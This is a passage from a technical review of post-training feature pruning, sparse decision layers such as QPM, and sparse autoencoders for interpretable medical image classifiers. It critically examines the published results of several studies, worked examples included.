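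*Post-training Feature Pruning for Fundus Images Classification* tested the method on five public datasets, covering diabetic retinopathy (DDR and Messidor-2), glaucoma (PAPILA) and mixtures of eye diseases (ODIR and RETINA). EfficientNetV2 is a CNN, ViT is a transformer, and CoAtNet combines the two designs. The supplement to the paper gives the number of features kept:

| Network | All features | DDR | Messidor-2 | PAPILA | ODIR | RETINA |
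|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 2,152 | 2,104 | 1,824 | 1,292 | 2,005 | 2,061 |
| ViT | 768 | 256 | 416 | 32 | 736 | 56 |
| CoAtNet | 1,024 | 103 | 32 | 30 | 656 | 410 |

The method removed up to 96% of the features in the networks with transformer parts, but between 2% and 40% in the only pure CNN. This doesn't prove that the CNN had less redundancy, because the method can't skip duplicate features and doesn't adjust the remaining weights.

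Pruning changed the AUC only slightly. Across the three networks on DDR, Messidor-2, PAPILA and RETINA, the AUC rose in 11 of 12 cases, by at most 1.6 percentage points. The PAPILA figures in the supplement imply a test set of 74 images, 24 of them with glaucoma, so a gain of about one point there could easily be due to chance.

Results on a different dataset are more informative, since a feature that encodes one clinic's camera should be useless at another. *Post-training Feature Pruning for Fundus Images Classification* reports that, for networks trained on DDR and tested on Messidor-2, pruning raised ViT's AUC from 69.2% to 71.7% and lowered EfficientNetV2's from 77.4% to 77.2%. For networks trained on Messidor-2 and tested on DDR, pruning raised ViT's AUC from 72.5% to 73.0% and EfficientNetV2's from 80.8% to 83.0%. This is modest evidence that some of the removed features were specific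 to one dataset.

A pruned network can also keep a good AUC while missing most diseased eyes. With the usual decision threshold of 0.5, pruning EfficientNetV2 on Messidor-2 reduced recall from 81.5% to 18.5%, so the network found 20 of 108 diseased eyes instead of 88, even though its AUC rose from 87.7% to 88.6%. The supplement suggests that the removed features contained information about rarer signs of disease. A simpler explanation is that pruning shifted all the scores. If the removed features had added about 1 to every patient's score, removing them would push many diseased eyes below the threshold without changing the order of patients, and so without changing the AUC. The same network shifted the other way on PAPILA, where recall rose from 66.7% to 83.3% and specificity, the share of healthy eyes classified correctly, fell from 82% to 54%. Choosing a new threshold after pruning might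 fix much of this.

Pruning features saves almost no time, because nearly all the computation happens in the layers that produce them. CoAtNet took 4.17 milliseconds per Messidor-2 image with 32 features and 4.32 with 1,024. A small set is therefore worth finding only if it generalises better or is easier to understand.

### When the selection has already seen the answers

A search over many features can find some that fit the data by chance. If a coin flip sets each of 1,024 features to 0 or 1 for each patient, the chance that a given feature matches all of ten patients' diagnoses is 1 in 1,024, so on average one feature will match perfectly. With 20 patients, an average of about six features would match at least 16 diagnoses. Only testing on new patients would show that these features are useless.

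This becomes a problem when researchers choose features using all their patients and only then set some aside for testing. In cross-validation, a common form of testing, researchers divide the patients into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. They have to select the features again in each round, using only the nine training parts.

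*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) reports that selecting features before cross-validation inflated the best AUC on all ten public radiomics datasets tested, by 0.02 to 0.15. In one dataset of 183 lung cancer patients, the AUC rose from 0.62, not much better than guessing, to 0.77. In a prostate cancer dataset with 100 patients and 7,105 features, it rose from 0.85 to a perfect 1.00. The inflation tended to be larger when there were fewer patients per feature, with a correlation of −0.72. Selecting from a layer of 1,024 features using a few hundred patients is in the range where this bias matters.

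Greedy feature pruning avoids this error by selecting features on the training images and using validation images to choose its settings. Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues also guided their search with validation slides and reported results on separate test slides. However, each run produced a front of feature sets, and they reported the one with the highest F1 without saying whether they measured it on the validation or the test slides. If they picked it on the test slides, the reported scores are too high. Even with a separate test set, the search can overfit the validation slides. It made 512,000 evaluations per run on 741 validation slides spread over 30 diagnoses, so it may have chosen some features because they happened to suit a few slides. This could also explain part of the instability.

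### Comparison with random subsets

Because redundancy is spread across wide layers, a random set of features may predict almost as well as a selected set of the same size. A selected set is therefore meaningful only if it predicts better than random ones. In *Optimized deep learning model for medical image diagnosis*, Samma, Bin Sama and Hamad (2025) used a swarm search, a relative of evolutionary search, to remove up to 86% of the 4,096 features of VGG-19. The remaining features classified skin lesions with just over 70% accuracy. But Nanda and colleagues could discard about as large a share of features at random from VGG16, a similar network, and still keep 90% of its accuracy on photographs. The percentage removed is therefore weak evidence that the search worked well.

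The best comparison from medical imaging uses handcrafted features. *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors* (Decoux, Duron and colleagues, 2023) tested seven selection methods on ten CT and MRI datasets with 105 to 606 features each. It combined each method with 14 classifiers and kept 10, 20 or 30 features. The baselines used all the features or random selections of the same sizes.

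| Selection | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.675 |
| Random forest importance (lowest of the seven methods) | 0.677 |
| All features | 0.695 |
| mRMR | 0.696 |
| Joint mutual information (highest of the seven methods) | 0.703 |

All seven methods beat random selection, but the best did so by only 0.028 AUC, and four did worse than using all the features. The choice of selection method explained 2% of the variation in AUC, while how patients were divided into training and test sets explained 9%. A study that compares two selection methods on one split could therefore easily pick the worse one.

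*On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that any arbitrary set of features is as good as any other. It reports that small random subsets matched or beat both the full set and published selections on 28 of 30 datasets, most of them measurements of gene activity. Its results don't support the claim when the sets are equally large. In the five comparisons where a published selection and a single random set had the same number of features, the published selection was 7 to 13 percentage points more accurate. With 50 genes, for instance, a published selection classified tumours from TCGA with 95.6% accuracy and a random one with 87.2%. The random sets caught up only when they were larger or when several classifiers with different random sets voted together. Some datasets also counted as matches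 when the random set came within 5% of the full one.

A random set a few times larger than the selected one often predicts about as well, so good accuracy doesn't show that the selected genes, or features, are the ones that matter biologically. Deep features in pathology provide similar evidence. *nnMIL* (2025), a method that trains on random subsets of a pathology network's features, performed about equally well across a wide range of settings. The exception was one task, where performance dipped with subsets of 384 to 640 features and recovered at 768.

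Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues didn't test random sets, so we don't know how much of the 89.2% depends on which ten features they chose. Comparing it with the average score of many random sets of ten would show whether the choice of features matters at all. A fairer test of the evolutionary search would be to draw 512,000 random sets, choose the best on the validation slides, and score it on the test slides, which gives random selection as many attempts as the search had.

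## Training the network to decide with a few features

A search that leaves the network unchanged can only choose among features that were trained alongside hundreds or thousands of others. If we then continue training with only the chosen features, they can adapt to working as a small set. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, cut a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from 2,048 features to 50 and fitted a new decision layer that used about five of them per class. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 44.8%, and retraining the layers underneath raised it to 72.8%.

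### Sparse decision layers

This line of work began with *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021), which kept the features of trained networks fixed and replaced only the decision layer. Its solver, glm-saga, fits the new weights with the elastic net penalty at a series of strengths, and the developer picks a compromise between few weights and high accuracy. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class gave 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the full layer.

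The sparse layer was also easier to summarise. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, accuracy was 69.8% with the sparse layer and 58.5% with the full one. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 10.8% with the sparse layer and 55.2% with the full one. The top ten features in the full layer were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary, as one would expect if many others carry the same information. Crowd workers also found the model's choices easier to predict with the sparse layer. They saw five features that the model used for an unnamed class and guessed which of three images it would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the full one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

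However, glm-saga's accuracy on ImageNet drops to 58.0% with five features per class. Different classes also use different features, so the layer still needs 1,627 of them, too many to study one by one. The SLDD-Model of Norrenbrock and colleagues (short for "sparse low-dimensional decision") limits both the features per class and the total. They picked 50 features, used glm-saga to connect each class to about five of them, froze these connections and retrained the rest of the network.

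With so few features, duplicates are costly. Before selecting any, the researchers therefore trained the network with an extra loss that rewards features for responding to different parts of the image:

L_div = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ max over d of ŝ_d(x,y)

Here ŝ_d(x,y) is the share of feature d's map that falls at position (x,y), calculated with a softmax so that the shares add up to 1. The researchers multiply it by the feature's relative strength in the image and its relative weight for the predicted class, so that absent or unused features hardly count. Suppose an image has two positions and two equally important features. If both features have a share of 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second, the larger shares at the two positions are 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss is −1.0. If the second feature instead has 0.1 at the first position and 0.9 at the second, the larger share is 0.9 at both positions,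 and the loss improves to −1.8.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the diversity loss raised the SLDD-Model's accuracy from 83.4% to 84.0%, compared with 86.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The loss may suit medical images less well. The density and shape of a breast mass appear in the same place, so the loss makes a network less likely to learn a separate feature for each. It also doesn't prevent two features from measuring the same property in different places.

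*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) then simplified the weights so that each feature counts for a class, counts against it or has no effect. A reader doesn't have to interpret a weight such as 0.37.

### How QPM chooses and assigns features

The SLDD-Model adds features one at a time, which can miss good combinations. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, instead choose all the features and assign them to classes in a single optimisation. Every choice is yes or no. Let s_d be 1 if the network keeps feature d, and let w_cd be 1 if class c uses it. QPM, short for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, looks for the choices that maximise

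Σ_c Σ_d a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ_d Σ_d′ r_dd′ s_d s_d′ + Σ_d b_d s_d

The first term rewards predictive features: a_cd is the correlation between feature d and the label for class c. The second penalises similar features. To calculate r_dd′, QPM lists each feature's correlations with all the classes and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, replacing negative values with zero. The third term favours features with concentrated maps, and developers can substitute another preference. Three constraints apply:

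- The network keeps a fixed number of features, usually 50.
- Every class uses the same number of them, usually five.
- No two classes use exactly the same set.

Suppose we want to keep three of four features and give two to each of three equally common skin conditions. These are the correlations:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acne | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
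| Eczema | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Psoriasis | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Features 1 and 2 have similar columns, with a cosine of 0.95. The formula counts each pair twice, so keeping both costs 1.9. All other pairs have negative cosines and cost nothing. If we leave out the third term, the best assignment for each possible selection is:

| Features kept | Acne | Eczema | Psoriasis | Reward | Penalty | Total |
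|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

QPM keeps features 1, 3 and 4, whereas without the penalty it would keep the two near-duplicates and feature 3. The last row shows why the classes need different sets. Features 3 and 4 would suit eczema slightly better, but psoriasis already has those, so the network would give both conditions the same score for every image.

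In the winning solution, eczema has to use feature 1, although that feature is slightly lower in eczema than elsewhere. Retraining can correct this while the assignments stay fixed. The training signal for a feature is the total probability the network gives to the classes using it, minus 1 if the correct class is among them. This signal raises feature 1 on eczema images, in proportion to the probability wrongly given to psoriasis, and lowers it on psoriasis images. Retraining therefore makes feature 1 detect something that acne and eczema share and psoriasis lacks.

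The finished model makes classes easy to compare. A class's score is the sum of its features. Acne and eczema share feature 1, so the score for acne minus the score for eczema is feature 4 minus feature 3. In one ImageNet model, Rottweilers and Dobermans differed only in the feature for the head, and the model confused the two breeds when the dog's head was hidden.

### What QPM achieved on photographs

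For the birds, a commercial solver usually found the best choices in under four hours. A three-day search, which followed the constraints more strictly, improved the objective by 0.5%, but the resulting networks were 0.1 percentage points less accurate, so the objective is only a rough guide to accuracy. The table compares QPM with the earlier models, all based on ResNet-50. Norrenbrock and colleagues retrained the earlier models themselves, so the SLDD-Model's figures differ slightly from those above.

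| Model | Features in total | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| glm-saga, features not retrained | 807–1,627 | 5 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Retraining accounts for most of the improvement over glm-saga, and the choice of selection method matters much less. The similarity penalty reduced duplication, lowering the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour from 0.34 to 0.23 on the bird images. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.0%, about as much as it varied between runs.

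QPM also relied less on shortcuts in a test that gave each bird species its own type of background during training and then shuffled the backgrounds. Accuracy was 33.8% for the ordinary network, 35.6% for glm-saga and 64.7% for QPM. Changing the third term of the objective to favour features that respond near the centre of the image raised QPM's accuracy to 68.9%. A similar preference might help a medical network ignore scanner marks at the edge of an image, but not a bandage next to a lesion.

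The weakness of all these models is that even a short list of features can be hard to interpret. With 200 species, five features per species and 50 features in total, each feature serves 20 species on average. On ImageNet, it serves 100 classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues want this sharing because it stops a feature from detecting only one class, but it also encourages the network to combine unrelated patterns. They acknowledge that QPM's features are generally polysemantic. For example, one feature separated two cowbird species by the red eye that only one of them has. It responded strongly to red eyes among similar species, but lost this sensitivity across all 200 species because it also responded to other things. They suggest that features may have one meaning within a group of similar classes and several meanings overall, but this example is their only evidence.

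*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) added a constraint that makes more pairs of similar classes share all but one of their features. The model can also list several classes when the evidence is too weak to choose one, as a doctor lists possible diagnoses. Calibration on separate images ensures that the list includes the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 90%, as long as new images come from the same source.

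A retrained network's features explain only that network. On the bird images, QPM and the ordinary ResNet-50 differ by 1.5 percentage points in accuracy, but they could disagree on 1.5% to 28.3% of the test images, depending on how much their errors overlap. A hospital therefore can't use a retrained replacement to understand the classifier it already has.

### Retraining only an adapter

Retraining a whole network takes a lot of computation, and a hospital may not want to alter a large general-purpose model. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) left such a model, the vision transformer DINOv2, unchanged and trained a small network, called an adapter, to turn DINOv2's output for each image patch into new features. It then averaged these features over the patches and applied QPM. With 50 features, accuracy was 88.3% on birds and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7%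 for a linear probe on DINOv2's 768-number summary of the image. A version with 40 features, of which each class used four, did equally well.

The results support letting features adapt. Adding layers to the adapter greatly improved accuracy when each class had only five features, but made hardly any difference when the decision layer used all of them. The results aren't evidence that fewer features are better, because the adapter can transform DINOv2's output in ways that a linear probe can't.

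The share of the heatmap that fell on the bird also rose, from 42.6% with the linear probe to 95.0%. Part of the training loss penalises activity anywhere in the feature maps, which discourages responses to the background. The rise shows that the heatmaps are more plausible, but not that the features are easier to understand. The method also depends heavily on the frozen model. Accuracy on birds was only 37.1% with the original DINO instead of DINOv2, so the method might not work with every medical foundation model. The study tested only birds and cars.

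### Why two classes are a problem

Many medical classifiers have only two answers, such as benign and malignant. QPM's similarity measure fails in this case, as the following derivation, which is this reference's own, shows. If y is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, the label for the benign class is 1 − y. A feature with a correlation of a with the malignant label therefore has a correlation of −a with the benign one. For two features with correlations a and a′, the cosine is

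(aa′ + aa′) / (√(2a²) × √(2a′²)) = aa′ / |aa′|

This similarity is 1 if both features favour the same class and −1 if they favour opposite classes, and QPM changes −1 to 0. A spiculation feature and a density feature whose correlations with the same class are 0.6 and 0.3 therefore count as perfect duplicates. But if one feature measures spiculation from 0 to 1 and another equals 1 minus that value, they count as completely different, even though either can be calculated from the other.

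The penalty then depends only on how many of the chosen features favour each class. If five favour each class, the penalty is always 40, whichever features are chosen. The choice therefore depends on the correlations and the preference for concentrated maps, neither of which prevents duplicates. Comparing the features' actual values, separately within the benign and the malignant images, would avoid this problem.

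A feature that both classes share adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect the decision and receives no training signal. Every useful feature must therefore belong to only one class. All the features assigned to the malignant class receive the same training signal from the classification loss, so nothing in that loss pushes one to detect spiculation and another to detect density.

Norrenbrock and colleagues keep fewer features than there are classes, which forces the features to be general. With two classes, this would leave one feature, which both classes would have to use, so their scores would always be equal. If the feature counted for one class and against the other, it would just be the malignancy score. The rule needs at least five classes, because each class must have a different set of features and all the sets must be the same size. Three features provide at most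 three sets of the same size, which is too few for four classes. Four features provide six pairs, enough for the five grades of diabetic retinopathy, but the explanation of each grade would then consist of only two features.

### A test on skin disease

In 2025, Norrenbrock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no suitable medical dataset for QPM. *IViT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the method to 19,000 skin images from public collections and hospital patients. Its network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, distinguishes acne, atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), psoriasis, warts, melanoma and normal skin. Li, Lin and colleagues kept 40 of the network's 768 features and assigned five to each class. The resulting network was 93.80% accurate, compared with 94.01% for the original, and misclassified 8 of 390 melanoma images. They had no test data from outside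 their own collection.

At least 13 of IViT's 40 features affect no diagnosis. Its six classes use five features each, and acne and atopic dermatitis share three of theirs, so at most 27 different features are used. A rule of fewer features than classes would have allowed no more than five features in total, so IViT has nothing like the forced sharing that QPM relies on.

The explanation works as intended for the two conditions that share features, atopic dermatitis and acne. Both use features 7, 19 and 34, which cancel out, so the choice between them depends on whether features 21 and 28 add up to more than features 3 and 12. Li and colleagues describe features 21 and 28 as responding to dry, scaly skin, and features 3 and 12 as responding to pimples and cysts.

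They judged interpretability mainly with formulas. The average similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour fell from 98.9% to 69.4%. They present this as a reduction in redundancy, but a feature is likely to have a closer neighbour among 768 features than among 40, so choosing 40 at random might also have lowered the figure. Two other measures got slightly worse. The score for responding to different parts of the image fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, and the score for generality from 61.0% to 56.7%. The first of these drops may be due to their diversity loss, which rewards each feature for having an uneven map but never compares one map with another, so five features that all respond to the same spot would satisfy it.

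The researchers also inspected heatmaps for a few example images and judged that the features matched what dermatologists look for. Dermatologists helped collect the data, assess cases and choose the settings, and some co-wrote the paper. But the paper reports no experiment in which dermatologists named the features without knowing the diagnosis, or made better decisions with the explanations. The descriptions of the features are therefore still hypotheses.

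*PiPViT* (2025) takes a related approach to retinal images, training a network together with a sparse decision layer. The layer combines learned visual patterns, called prototypes, which the study compares with known signs of disease.

### Pruning guided by explanations

Another approach uses explanation methods to decide what to remove from a medical network. In *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each neuron in a network contributed to its predictions on ten training images per class, then set the weights of the lowest-scoring neurons to zero. They tried three ways of calculating the contributions on two CNNs and a vision transformer, using bone X-rays, endoscopy images, fetal ultrasound and what appear from the paper's references to be chest X-rays.

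They describe 40–50% pruning as "lossless", but their averages don't support this. Removing 30% of the neurons lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on how they calculated the contributions and chose the images. Removing 50% lowered it by 20 to 26 points. Results for individual designs varied widely around these averages. The transformer often lost less than 5% of its accuracy with 65–80% of its neurons removed, while ResNet-50 usually stayed within that limit only when 25–35% were removed.

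They don't describe retraining after pruning, which might have recovered much of the loss. Zewudie and colleagues pruned a third of the parameters from a trachoma network and retrained it, with no loss of accuracy. The two studies removed different parts of different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Interpretability-aware pruning doesn't make the remaining features easier to interpret, despite its name. Malik and colleagues also compared their three rankings only with one another, not with random removal, so the networks may simply have had more neurons than they needed.

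## Replacing the original features with new ones that are easier to read

Selecting features can isolate a clinical finding only if some feature already measures that finding alone. Suppose a layer has two features:

feature 1 = 2 × spiculation + density

feature 2 = spiculation + 2 × density

Spiculation and density remain mixed whether we keep one feature or both. But 2 × feature 1 − feature 2 equals 3 × spiculation, so this combination isolates spiculation. If a finding is spread over many features, combining them into new features may be the only way to separate it. However, each new feature can depend on all the original ones, so the network still has to compute them all. We also have to find the right combinations without knowing which findings the layer contains.

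### Uncorrelated and independent components

PCA, which researchers also use to measure redundancy, is the oldest way to build replacement features. Suppose four kinds of breast mass are equally common:

| Spiculated | Dense | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 + feature 2 | Feature 1 − feature 2 | 2 × feature 1 − feature 2 | 2 × feature 2 − feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
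| Yes | No | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Apart from scaling, PCA returns the sum and the difference. The sum explains 90% of the variance, but it depends only on how many of the two signs are present. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because the sum must be 3 if the difference is 1 or −1, and 0 or 6 if the difference is 0.

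Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for combinations of the original features whose values give no information about one another. In this example, they are the last two columns, which measure spiculation and density. A mixture of independent quantities tends to have a more bell-shaped distribution than the quantities themselves, so ICA searches for the least bell-shaped combinations. For instance, the sum takes its middle value half the time, while the last two columns take only their extreme values.

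ICA can't separate findings whose distributions are bell-shaped, and the sign and scale of its components are arbitrary. A bigger problem in medicine is that it assumes the findings occur independently. If most spiculated masses were also dense, ICA might return two components that don't correspond to spiculation and density.

### Three components from a retinopathy network

de la Torre, Valls and colleagues (2018), in *Identification and Visualization of the Underlying Independent Causes*, applied both methods to a small CNN that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (healthy) to 4. They had trained it on 75,650 retinal photographs, and its last layer had 64 features. They proceeded as follows:

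1. Compute the 64 features for every training photograph and apply PCA. Ten components explained 99% of the variance, so the layer was highly redundant.
2. Apply ICA several times, asking for a different number of components each time.
3. Train a new linear classifier on each set of components and measure its quadratic weighted kappa on 3,000 validation photographs.
4. Choose the smallest number of components that costs little accuracy. With three components, kappa was 0.790, compared with 0.800 for the original network.

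Both kappas come from the same validation photographs used to choose the number of components, so the kappa for three components may be slightly too high. Only 61 of these photographs showed grade 3, so we can infer little about that grade from the overall kappa.

Reducing 64 features to 3 components is a smaller change than it seems, because the original classifier already used at most four combinations of its features. Its decision layer computes a score for each of the five grades as a weighted sum of the features. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, and four differences determine all the others. By the same argument, a classifier that separates benign from malignant masses uses only one combination, the malignancy score. A small number of combinations therefore doesn't show that people can understand them.

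De la Torre and colleagues used relevance propagation to trace each component back to the image and find out what it responded to. This method divides a component's value among the features that produced it, then divides each feature's share among its inputs in the layer below, and continues down to the pixels. It produced three maps for each photograph. Negative values indicated disease, so the researchers looked for the pixels that lowered each component most.

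Clinicians helped interpret the components. De la Torre and colleagues reported that the map of one component matched real lesions almost perfectly, although they gave no counts of hits and misses. The other two components picked up regularities not directly related to relevant lesions. The researchers concluded that ICA had separated the lesions from blink artefacts, noise and other patterns in the images.

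However, the two unexplained components still affect the grade. In one grade 3 photograph, one of them pointed towards a healthy eye and the other towards disease. The component that matched lesions seems to cover lesions in general rather than a single type. We would expect this if microaneurysms, bleeding and other signs accumulate together as the disease advances, because ICA can't separate signs that rarely occur apart.

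### How a sparse autoencoder works

PCA and standard ICA produce at most as many components as there are features, so they can't give each pattern its own component if superposition has packed more patterns than features into the layer. A sparse autoencoder can, because its dictionary may have many more entries than the layer has features. It consists of two small layers:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x)

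decoder: x̂ = W_dec z

Here x is the original feature vector and z lists the activity of each dictionary entry. Each column of W_dec is one entry, stored as a direction in the original feature space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activity and adds them up to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the sparsity rule, which penalises total activity. Without a sparsity rule, a large dictionary could reconstruct the features in many ways, most of them no easier to read than the original. Many recent versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit, called TopK, which keeps the k most active entries and sets the rest to zero.

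The earlier example of three findings stored in two features shows how this can undo superposition. Suppose training has found the three arrows A, B and C, and that the encoder and decoder both use them:

| Findings present | Original features | Encoder output before ReLU (A, B, C) | Active entries (A, B, C) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.87 |
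| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.43 |

ReLU removes the interference, so two features that each mixed several findings become three entries with one finding each. When A and B occur together, the right entries are active but at only half the correct strength. Real training is harder because the arrows aren't known in advance, so the dictionary has to be learned from the feature vectors alone.

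Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, showed that a sparse autoencoder can separate mixed features in a CNN. One InceptionV1 feature responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the mixed entry became weaker and the other two became stronger. Gorton presents this as an example rather than a systematic test. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) made a more systematic comparison and reports that sparse autoencoders matched labelled concepts in photographs better than PCA and two other older methods on almost every measure.

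### How much a few entries can predict

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on feature vectors that two pretrained models produced for 909,873 images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. BiomedParse, which specialises in biomedical images, has 1,536 features, and DINOv3, a general-purpose transformer, has 1,024. They trained dictionaries of up to 8,192 entries and measured how well the entries identified anatomy.

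Ten entries recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC of 0.907. This percentage overstates the result, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would recover 55%. By this reference's calculation, the ten entries had an AUC of about 0.80, or roughly 73% of the original vector's gain over chance. For DINOv3, the equivalent figure is 61%. The values below for the two trained models' dictionaries are also calculated from the published percentages.

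| Input to the classifier | BiomedParse AUC | DINOv3 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature vector | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Best full dictionary | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Ten entries | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Dictionaries for an untrained BiomedParse | 0.61–0.65 | – |

For BiomedParse, most of the loss seems to come from replacing the original vector with a dictionary, and cutting the dictionary to ten entries adds little to it.

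As a control, shown in the last row, Wesp and colleagues trained dictionaries on features from an untrained BiomedParse with random weights. The reconstructions still explained up to 91.5% of the variance, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that the entries mean anything. The control doesn't test whether the choice of entries matters. That would require comparing the chosen entries with ten picked at random.

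The scans also contained no diseased cases. The results show that a few entries can identify a good deal of anatomy, but not that they can diagnose disease. *GeoSAE* (2026) provides some evidence about disease, reporting that 16 entries from a brain MRI transformer predicted progression to Alzheimer's better than the model's full feature vector.

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) studied a mammogram CNN, an EfficientNet-B5 pretrained on images paired with radiology reports. Its last layer has 2,048 features at each position, which a sparse autoencoder converted into 16,384 entries. Passing the features reconstructed from these entries to the original classifier lowered the AUC by less than 2% for both masses and suspicious calcifications.

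Nakka then ranked the entries by their average activity, separately for images with and without the finding, and set all but the top entries to zero. Keeping the top ten from each ranking, up to 20 entries in total, almost restored the original AUC in several cases. In the opposite experiment, setting more than about ten top entries to zero reduced the AUC sharply. The classifier's weights stayed fixed in both experiments, so the results show what that classifier relies on.

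### Using entries to find confounders

A dictionary can also reveal signals that a classifier shouldn't be using. Nakka examined the ten highest-ranked entries for suspicious calcifications and found that seven were strongly active inside the areas annotators had marked. Another, entry 15699, was active in the background whether or not calcifications were present, both before and after fine-tuning. Nakka concluded that the classifier relied partly on irrelevant background.

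This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Ranking by average activity puts any entry that is always active near the top, even if it has no effect on the diagnosis. An entry that is equally active in every image adds about the same amount to every score, so it may not change which patients the classifier flags. Removing entry 15699 alone would test this, but Nakka removed entries only in groups. *Mammo-FM* (2025) instead ranks the 16,384 entries of its mammography dictionary by their Shapley values for predicted cancer risk. These values measure an entry's effect rather than its activity, but they would still divide the credit among duplicate entries.

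The match with marked areas was also weaker when Nakka measured it. Nakka drew boxes around the most active areas and counted a box as correct if it overlapped enough with the annotated one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ten entries averaged 0.11 for calcifications and 0.17 for masses, although the calcification entries had seemed better aligned by eye. Calcifications are tiny, so coarse maps may highlight the right place and still fail this test.

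In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) tested more directly whether a classifier depends on particular entries. Gleason grading describes prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged, using patterns from 3 to 5, with 5 the most severe. The researchers built a dictionary of 2,048 entries from a pathology transformer, then trained it further on outlines drawn by pathologists. This further training linked 69 entries to six kinds of gland structure. A separate grading network used all 2,048 entries.

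| Pattern | Linked entries set to zero | Change in predictions of that pattern | Change after removing random entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

Zafeiriou and colleagues matched the random sets to the linked entries in number and in how often they were active, but not in how strongly. The 69 linked entries make up 3% of the dictionary but account for about 42% of the activity in tumour tissue. Removing that much activity might disrupt the network whatever the entries represent. About half of the pattern 4 predictions remained after the removal, so other entries must contain evidence for that pattern.

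Replacing the original features with dictionary entries didn't make grading much worse. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks, one on the original features and one on the entries, and scored the overlap between predicted and reference regions from 0 to 1. On biopsies from the same source as the training data, the average score was 0.742 with the original features and 0.728 with the entries. On pattern 5 at another hospital, the entries scored higher, at 0.507 compared with 0.439 for the original features.

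### Few entries per image, many in total

A sparse autoencoder describes each image with a few active entries, but different images use different ones. The dictionary as a whole is usually larger than the feature vector it replaces:

| Study | Original features | New features in total | Number in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Torre and colleagues | 64 | 3 | 3 per image |
| Wesp and colleagues | 1,536 | 8,192 | 10 in the reduced test |
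| Nakka | 2,048 | 16,384 | 10 to 20 in the reduced test |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | 1,536 | 2,048 | about 48 per tissue patch |

This affects how much work it takes to validate a model. A doctor reading one report may have to consider only ten entries, but someone has to check every entry that could appear in one. At ten minutes each, checking 8,192 entries would take almost 1,400 hours.

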